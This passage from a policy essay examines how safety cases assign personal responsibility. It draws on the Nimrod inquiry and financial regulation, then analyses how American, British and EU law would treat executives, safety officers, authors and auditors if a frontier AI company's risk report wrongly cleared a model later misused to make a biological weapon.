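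A signatory can avoid these traps only by knowing how to look for them. Baber could have opened the hazard log, counted the open entries and asked BAE why there were so many, which would have taken ten minutes and no expertise in fuel systems. But only an engineer who understands how fuel can reach a hot duct could judge whether H73 was really tolerable, and making Baber accountable would not have given him that knowledge if he lacked it.

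Critics also need some power over the decision. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching it in the cold. Their competence was not in doubt, but *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, describes how pressure on the contractor and NASA kept their warnings from stopping the launch. The paper recommends that a safety case assign responsibility for making claims, challenging them, and settling disputes about them. It also warns against treating documents as a "talisman" that shows the safety process is working.

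Auditors may miss all this if they check only whether the paperwork is complete. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told Lord Cullen that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The Nimrod safety case was properly signed, so an auditor of that kind might not have found its faults.

### What the ministry did next

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry identify "duty holders" for each group of aircraft at three levels, from the top of the service down to the unit, each personally responsible for airworthiness. He wanted the ministry to set out each person's responsibilities in a simple "letter of airworthiness authority", which would make clear that the person who delegates a task remains responsible too. Eagles could not then have delegated the Nimrod safety case to Walsh and treated it as Walsh's responsibility alone.

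He combined this with measures on competence. Engineers in airworthiness posts above a certain rank would have to be chartered and have suitable experience with aircraft in service. Everyone responsible for airworthiness would have formal training, an examination and periodic reassessment. Engineers would also be able to contact the regulator without going through their superiors.

The government accepted most of this and set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. But it rejected Haddon-Cave's proposal for a single professional body that could set ethical standards for safety experts and accredit them, preferring to work with the existing engineering institutions. So the ministry made individuals more clearly responsible, but did not create a new outside body that could remove a poor safety specialist from the profession.

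The ministry also declined to rename safety cases "risk cases". Its only stated objection was that a new name would cause confusion, and it accepted the aim of reminding people that no system is completely safe. Feakins and colleagues cite this decision in criticising AI researchers. But Haddon-Cave was proposing a more honest name for the safety case, whereas the researchers mean a separate argument that the system is dangerous. AI regulators can therefore learn very little from the decision about whether to ask for such an argument.

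About two years later, the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* recorded that the ministry had appointed the duty holders and issued the letters, and that the duty holders said they understood them. Front-line staff were increasingly involved in safety cases. But the panel found that it might still be unclear who owned a safety case during design and who owned it once the aircraft was in service. Keeping enough suitably qualified and experienced people remained difficult, and the new regulator was itself short of staff.

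The panel did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter or more consistent. It also did not establish how well the ministry's buyers could now question what industry told them, something Baber's team had failed to do. Its report is good evidence that an organisation can name responsible people within two years, but not that the safety cases those people own are any better. Testing that would require taking safety cases from before and after the reform, removing the dates and names, and asking competent assessors to look for missed hazards.

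### Bankers, company accounts and safety cases

Finance has tried personal accountability on a much larger scale. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, people need regulators' approval to take a bank's most senior jobs. Each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can act against the manager if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Managers may delegate, but they must choose an appropriate person and oversee the work effectively.

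That rule on delegation fits Nimrod well. It would have required Eagles to ask whether Walsh could manage the project and to check from time to time that he was managing it, but not to understand every fuel coupling. A frontier AI company could adopt the same rule for the executive responsible for its risk reports.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. They declare that they have reviewed the report, that as far as they know it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that they have evaluated the controls meant to alert them to problems. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report commits a crime.

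The effect of these signatures is hard to isolate. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also introduced new checks on companies' internal controls and created the board that oversees auditors, which Brundage and his co-authors would like to copy for frontier AI. The Senior Managers Regime was one of many reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A simple comparison of companies' behaviour before and after would attribute the effects of all the other changes to the signatures.

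Even a clear improvement in company accounts would be limited evidence about safety cases. Accountants have detailed, agreed rules for measuring profit, and auditors can check reported cash against bank records. False accounts also tend to be discovered when the money runs out, often while the executives who signed them can still be held responsible. But someone who signs a bad safety case for a rare hazard has a good chance of retiring before anyone finds out. The Nimrod's first hot-air duct was installed about 37 years before XV230 was lost.

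The comparison works best for plain facts about the work. If BAE had needed a manager to certify how many hazards were still open when it handed over the safety case, the manager would have had to give the real figure or tell a specific lie. Either would have been much harder to get past the ministry than a vague impression given at a presentation. The certificate would not have prevented the later decision to call H73 tolerable, because the people who made that bad judgement may well have believed it.

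A frontier AI company could apply this to its next risk report. Suppose the report relies on 50 planned tests, and 20 are unfinished when the chief executive has to decide whether to approve it. If the form required only a signature, the chief executive could approve the report after watching a good presentation. A better form would ask them to write down how many tests were unfinished, which parts of the report they had read themselves, whose judgement they had relied on for the rest, and whether any author or reviewer still disagreed. It would then be difficult for the chief executive to sign without finding out that two-fifths of the tests were unfinished, even though they would still not be an expert on biological weapons or scheming.

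## Who would answer in law for a frontier model's safety argument?

Suppose the chief executive of a San Francisco AI company with annual revenue of $10 billion approves a risk report, which the company publishes in March 2028. The report wrongly concludes that the company's new model can't materially help an untrained person make a biological weapon. In September a man with no scientific training uses the model to grow a pathogen, releases it in Chicago and kills 60 people. The company's own policy designates a safety officer, a machine-learning researcher was the report's lead author, and an outside reviewer had agreed with its conclusion.

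What happens to these people depends on why the report was wrong. It may have been an honest mistake, if competent people tested the model thoroughly and the attacker found a method nobody in the field had thought of. It may have been careless, if the testers spent one afternoon on the model and none was a biologist. Or it may have been a lie, if the chief executive read about a trial in which novices did much better with the model and told the author to leave it out.

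### What the company would pay

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI risk, and all three would apply by 2028. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 (the text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says Illinois's law takes effect the same day, with compulsory audits a year later. However, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also delays the duty to publish a safety framework until 2028.

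The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment, which can go in a system card. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. None of the three laws requires a safety case or says who is competent to write the assessment.

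All three forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. They exempt statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption requires both, so it covers an honest, reasonable mistake but probably not a careless report, even if its writers believed it.

An author's competence could matter in court here. To show that the claim about biological weapons was unreasonable, an attorney general could ask who wrote it, what they knew about biology and whether anyone qualified had checked the tests. Role profiles and assessment records like those a nuclear licensee keeps would help the company answer, although no state requires it to keep them.

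The company would also have a technical defence, because information doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if it is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. Its lawyers would search textbooks for everything the attacker got from the model. The defence would be fairly strong if he had only asked for facts, but much weaker if he had given the model details of his failed experiments and got back advice on what to change.

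Even if the company lost, the fine would be small relative to its revenue. California can impose up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can each impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If each state treated the false claim as a single first violation, the company would pay at most $3 million, or 0.03% of its annual revenue. The total could rise if the company had also broken its own framework or reported the attack late. California allows 15 days for reporting such an incident, and the other two states allow 72 hours.

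Earlier versions of the California and New York laws were much harsher. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had first tried to regulate frontier models with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that legislators amended SB 53 to lower its maximum penalty from $10 million and to exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York also cut its original penalties of $10 million and $30 million by 90%. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the original act in December 2025 and signed the amendment the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

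The European Union can fine the company far more. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A provider that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if it gives the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request, even through negligence. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, a hundred times the combined American figure.

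A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 explains how providers can comply with the Act. A company that signs its safety chapter sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it in Europe. The report includes an argument that the model's risks are acceptable, which makes it quite close to a safety case. The code also calls for evaluation teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk, and it mentions a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience as a suitable qualification. This requirement applies to the people who run the tests, not to whoever writes the argument.

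| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must publish | A framework, and a summary of the risk assessment for each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | No risk report; signatories of the code report to the AI Office and publish summaries where necessary |
| Who must sign or hold a post | Nobody | Three contacts for officials | Three contacts; the lead auditor signs the audit | Under the code, executives with assigned responsibility for risk |
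| What counts as a false statement | A materially false or misleading one, unless made reasonably and in good faith | The same | The same | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can the penalty fall on an employee? | No | No | No | No |

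The victims' families would get none of this money, because only the state attorneys general can sue for the penalties. WSGR Data Advisor notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, while California does not. All three laws leave other law in place, so the families could still sue the company for negligence. The company would blame the attacker, and the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible.

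A negligence claim might well cost the company more than all the fines, but nobody knows how the courts would decide it. OpenAI already faces a class action over a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs rely on a California computer-fraud law and argue that OpenAI can't avoid liability by saying that its system acted autonomously. In its share prospectus, Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

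### Could a court punish the chief executive?

All four sets of rules penalise the developer, not its chief executive. Illinois defines "person" to include an individual, but an individual would count as a large frontier developer only if they trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue. The chief executive who removed the trial from the report would therefore pay no penalty under any of the four sets of rules.

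Other law might still apply, such as the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which American courts have long held some executives personally responsible for their companies' offences. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, after inspectors found rodents in a food warehouse. Park had delegated the cleaning, but the Court held that this didn't excuse him if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to use it. The prosecution didn't have to prove that he knew about the rodents.

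Park paid a fine of $250. The doctrine can also lead to prison, as it did for two executives of an Iowa egg company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. Each received a three-month sentence.

The doctrine would fit the careless report well, because a chief executive could have insisted on a biologist. But prosecutors first need a statute that makes the company's conduct a crime. Food law does this, and some environmental laws expressly extend their criminal penalties to responsible corporate officers. The state AI laws create only civil penalties, and no federal statute makes it a crime to release an inadequately tested frontier model.

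California's attorney general could try to hold an AI company's officers personally liable under a civil version of the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In *People v. Roscoe* (2008), a California appeal court used the doctrine to hold company officers liable for civil penalties over an underground fuel tank. Those officers controlled the company that broke the rules, much as a chief executive controls an AI company. But SB 53 expressly places its penalty on a "large frontier developer" and doesn't mention officers, so a court might reasonably conclude that legislators didn't intend to include them.

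In Britain, section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes a director or senior manager guilty of the company's offence if it happened with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. Consent means knowing what is going on and agreeing to it, while connivance means knowing and doing nothing about it. Neglect can include failing to ask about something that should have worried them. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

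To convict the chief executive, prosecutors would first have to show that the company itself had committed an offence. The most likely offence is failing to run its business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it doesn't expose members of the public to risks to their health or safety. The attack in Chicago would probably be beyond the reach of British prosecutors. If it had happened in Leeds and the company had developed the model in London, they could argue that releasing a poorly tested model exposed the public to a risk that the company could have reduced. The company would reply that Parliament wrote the law with factories and building sites in mind, and that a murderer had caused the deaths. A prosecution is conceivable, but it would be the first of its kind.

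Shareholders may be a more immediate threat than prosecutors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the directors of an American company and the officers who sign its registration statement can be personally liable to investors for material falsehoods in it. They have a defence if they investigated reasonably and believed the statement, but the company itself does not. If the company had copied its claim about biological weapons into the registration statement when it sold shares, the chief executive could be liable for a careless falsehood as well as a lie. But any damages would go to investors who had lost money on their shares, not to the families in Chicago.

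Directors of a Delaware company must also make a good-faith effort to oversee its most serious risks. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A Delaware court later held that officers have similar duties. These cases are hard to win, and a board that receives regular safety reports has a good defence even if the reports are mediocre.

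The chief executive who lied would face the greatest legal risk if they had repeated the lie to the federal government. Anyone who knowingly makes a material false statement to a federal agency about something within its jurisdiction commits a crime and can go to prison for up to five years. The same false claim on the company's website would not normally fall under this law, so the chief executive's personal risk might depend on whether the company had sent the report to a federal agency.

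### The safety officer and the lead author

No state requires the company to have a safety officer. New York and Illinois require it to name three contacts, but the main contact's job is to receive questions from officials. Illinois auditors must also assess whether the company has designated and "empowered" senior people to carry out its framework.

The European code goes further. Its signatories make executives responsible for managing systemic risk and assign at least one executive to support and monitor that work. That executive must not also run the business activities that create the risk, so the head of model development could not be the company's only safety officer. If the monitoring fails, the Commission can fine the company but not the executive.

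For the officer in San Francisco, the main risk is therefore dismissal. In Britain, a sufficiently senior officer might also be liable under section 37. The courts have limited "manager" in provisions like this one to people with real authority over company policy. A safety officer who could delay a release would probably qualify, but one who only advised the chief executive might not. The test gives an officer worried about liability a reason to prefer a job with less power, when the company needs a safety officer with more.

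The AI laws pose little risk to the lead author, and those in California and Illinois offer some protection. Both states protect employees responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would normally include a risk report's author. The company may not retaliate against such an employee for telling the attorney general that it has broken the law, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe so. It must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee on its investigation every month. New York's act has no equivalent.

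These rights matter most when the chief executive lies. An author who is told to leave out the alarming trial could report it to the attorney general, and in California could sue over any retaliation and recover legal fees. A false statement in a risk report violates the act, so the author wouldn't have to prove that an attack was likely. An author who thought the evidence supported a "medium" rating but lost the argument would have a weaker case, because the chief executive's "low" might still be reasonable.

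If the author had been careless, the families could in principle sue the author personally for negligence, but they would probably sue the company, which has far more money. California law also generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of their work. In Britain, every employee has a legal duty to take reasonable care for people their work may affect. A prosecutor could try to apply this duty to a risk report, but would have to explain why a researcher should stand trial for a document that more senior people had approved.

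### The only signature that a state requires

The report's outside reviewer would probably face no official penalty. But from 2028, a large developer subject to the Illinois law must also hire an independent auditor every year. The lead auditor must sign the audit report to certify its results, and the report must list everyone who worked on it.

Illinois also lets a developer choose anyone to write its risk assessment, but requires an audit firm to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The firm and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the findings.

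The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. An auditor could correctly report that the company had followed its framework even if the framework required only one afternoon of testing. A diligent auditor would have to examine the tests themselves to decide whether the claim about biological weapons was misleading, but the act doesn't specify how thoroughly. The auditor could also point out that the framework was poor, though the act provides only for recommendations on compliance.

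Under the act, the state can fine a company for failing to get an audit, but it can't penalize an auditor who signs a bad report, either with a fine or by striking them off a register. Officials may also find it hard to judge the auditor's work, because they see only a redacted copy of the report. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

The families could sue a careless auditor. American courts have traditionally made it hard for strangers to sue accountants over careless audits, partly because so many people could bring claims. A claim for deaths would be stronger than one for lost investments, but the families would still have to show that the auditor's mistake helped cause the attack. If the company had planned to release the model whatever the auditor found, the auditor could argue that a better audit would have changed nothing.

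### Promises from Washington

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to use internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the staff who oversee this enough authority, undergo independent audits, and have a board committee review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

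Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to each form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for technical controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could keep its promise even if its auditor never finished.

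The commitment gives nobody at these companies a personal legal duty, but it could have indirect legal effects. Under SB 53, a large developer that copied the promises into its published framework would have to keep them or risk a penalty. A board committee that received a warning about biological weapons would find it much harder to tell a Delaware court that it had known nothing.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a stronger bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, as described in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), an under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license independent verifiers. The largest developers would have to hire these verifiers for continuing assessments of their governance, monitoring and safeguards. Licensing would add an outside check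 on reviewers that Illinois lacks, because the government can normally refuse or withdraw a licence. The main duties Restrepo lists fall on developers and verifiers as organisations, so the bill does not appear to make any executive personally responsible for a risk report.

Its prospects are poor for now, because Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. In the hypothetical case, one of these evaluators might have noticed the missing biologist or heard about the suppressed trial. These measures would constrain companies before an accident, which may well be more useful than punishing somebody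 afterwards, but they would not impose personal duties on executives.

The closest precedent for a personal duty is still the nominated individual in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. None of the American laws or proposals described here has an equivalent, though a similar clause would fit easily into a law that already requires companies to publish risk assessments.

### Should executives be personally liable?

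The best argument for personal liability is that some harms are too large for a company to pay for. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, called this the "deterrence trap" in a 1981 article on corporate punishment. A company can't pay a fine larger than everything it has. If the pathogen had spread from Chicago and killed a million people, the company would have gone bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, and a larger maximum fine would have made no difference. A chief executive can still be imprisoned when the company has no money left.

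Ordinary fines, by contrast, are too small. Giorgos Tsetis, an entrepreneur who has invested in Anthropic and xAI, complains that companies can treat them as "just another line item". In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) says that personal liability at his former food-supplement company made him look for risks that weren't on any checklist and ensure that bad news reached him early. He wants consequences for AI leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems. His account of his own conduct is sincere but not neutral, and the Nimrod inquiry shows that people can sign carelessly when they feel sure nothing is wrong.

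Reinier Kraakman, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, was more cautious in a 1984 article on how the law controls companies. He argued that the company should normally pay, and that managers should be personally liable only as a supplement, where penalties on the company don't work. A company can spread a loss among its shareholders, but a manager may lose everything, and will therefore demand higher pay, insurance or a promise that the company will cover the cost. If the company does cover it, personal liability largely stops being a threat. Managers may also become too cautious and reject projects that are worth the risk. That would be a drawback in a business such as a supermarket, but the public may want some excess caution from a company whose model might help somebody start an epidemic.

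Frontier AI fits Kraakman's exception fairly well, since a company may be unable to pay for the worst accidents. That supports making some executives liable for some decisions, but not making every author liable for every mistake.

Liability could also make risk reports less informative. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that the law's ban on misleading statements encourages companies to say as little as possible about catastrophic risk. Large developers still have to publish summaries of their assessments, but they could replace "we found no uplift in a trial of 40 novices" with "we assessed the model using a range of methods", which is much harder to prove false. A company's lawyers would probably insist on the vaguer wording if the chief executive could go to prison over a specific claim.

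A severe personal penalty would defeat much of the purpose of the state laws if it persuaded companies to write vaguer reports. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. The law relies on companies to share what they know, because they have much of the expertise, and on the government to check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours starting with compulsory transparency, since the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

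Hindsight would also make negligence hard to judge. After 60 deaths, one afternoon of testing looks reckless, but three weeks might too. A jury would know which experiment the testers should have run, whereas the testers had to choose among hundreds. Without an agreed standard for such tests, a prosecutor and a chief executive accused of negligence would both struggle to argue their side.

Most of these objections would be weak if the offence were limited to dishonesty. A legislature could require the company to nominate a senior executive for each risk report, and punish that executive for knowingly including a false result or omitting one that contradicts the conclusion. To discourage vagueness, the law could also list what each report must contain, such as the number of testers, their expertise, how long they worked and any results they disagreed about. The chief executive who removed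 the trial of novices would then face prosecution, but the team that made an honest mistake and the author who told the truth about a badly designed test would not.

The careless report is the difficult case. Such a law would have required the company to publish that its testers spent one afternoon on the model and that none of them was a biologist. The executive could sign that statement truthfully and commit no offence. But the company might not want to publish it, and anyone who read it in March would have had six months to object.
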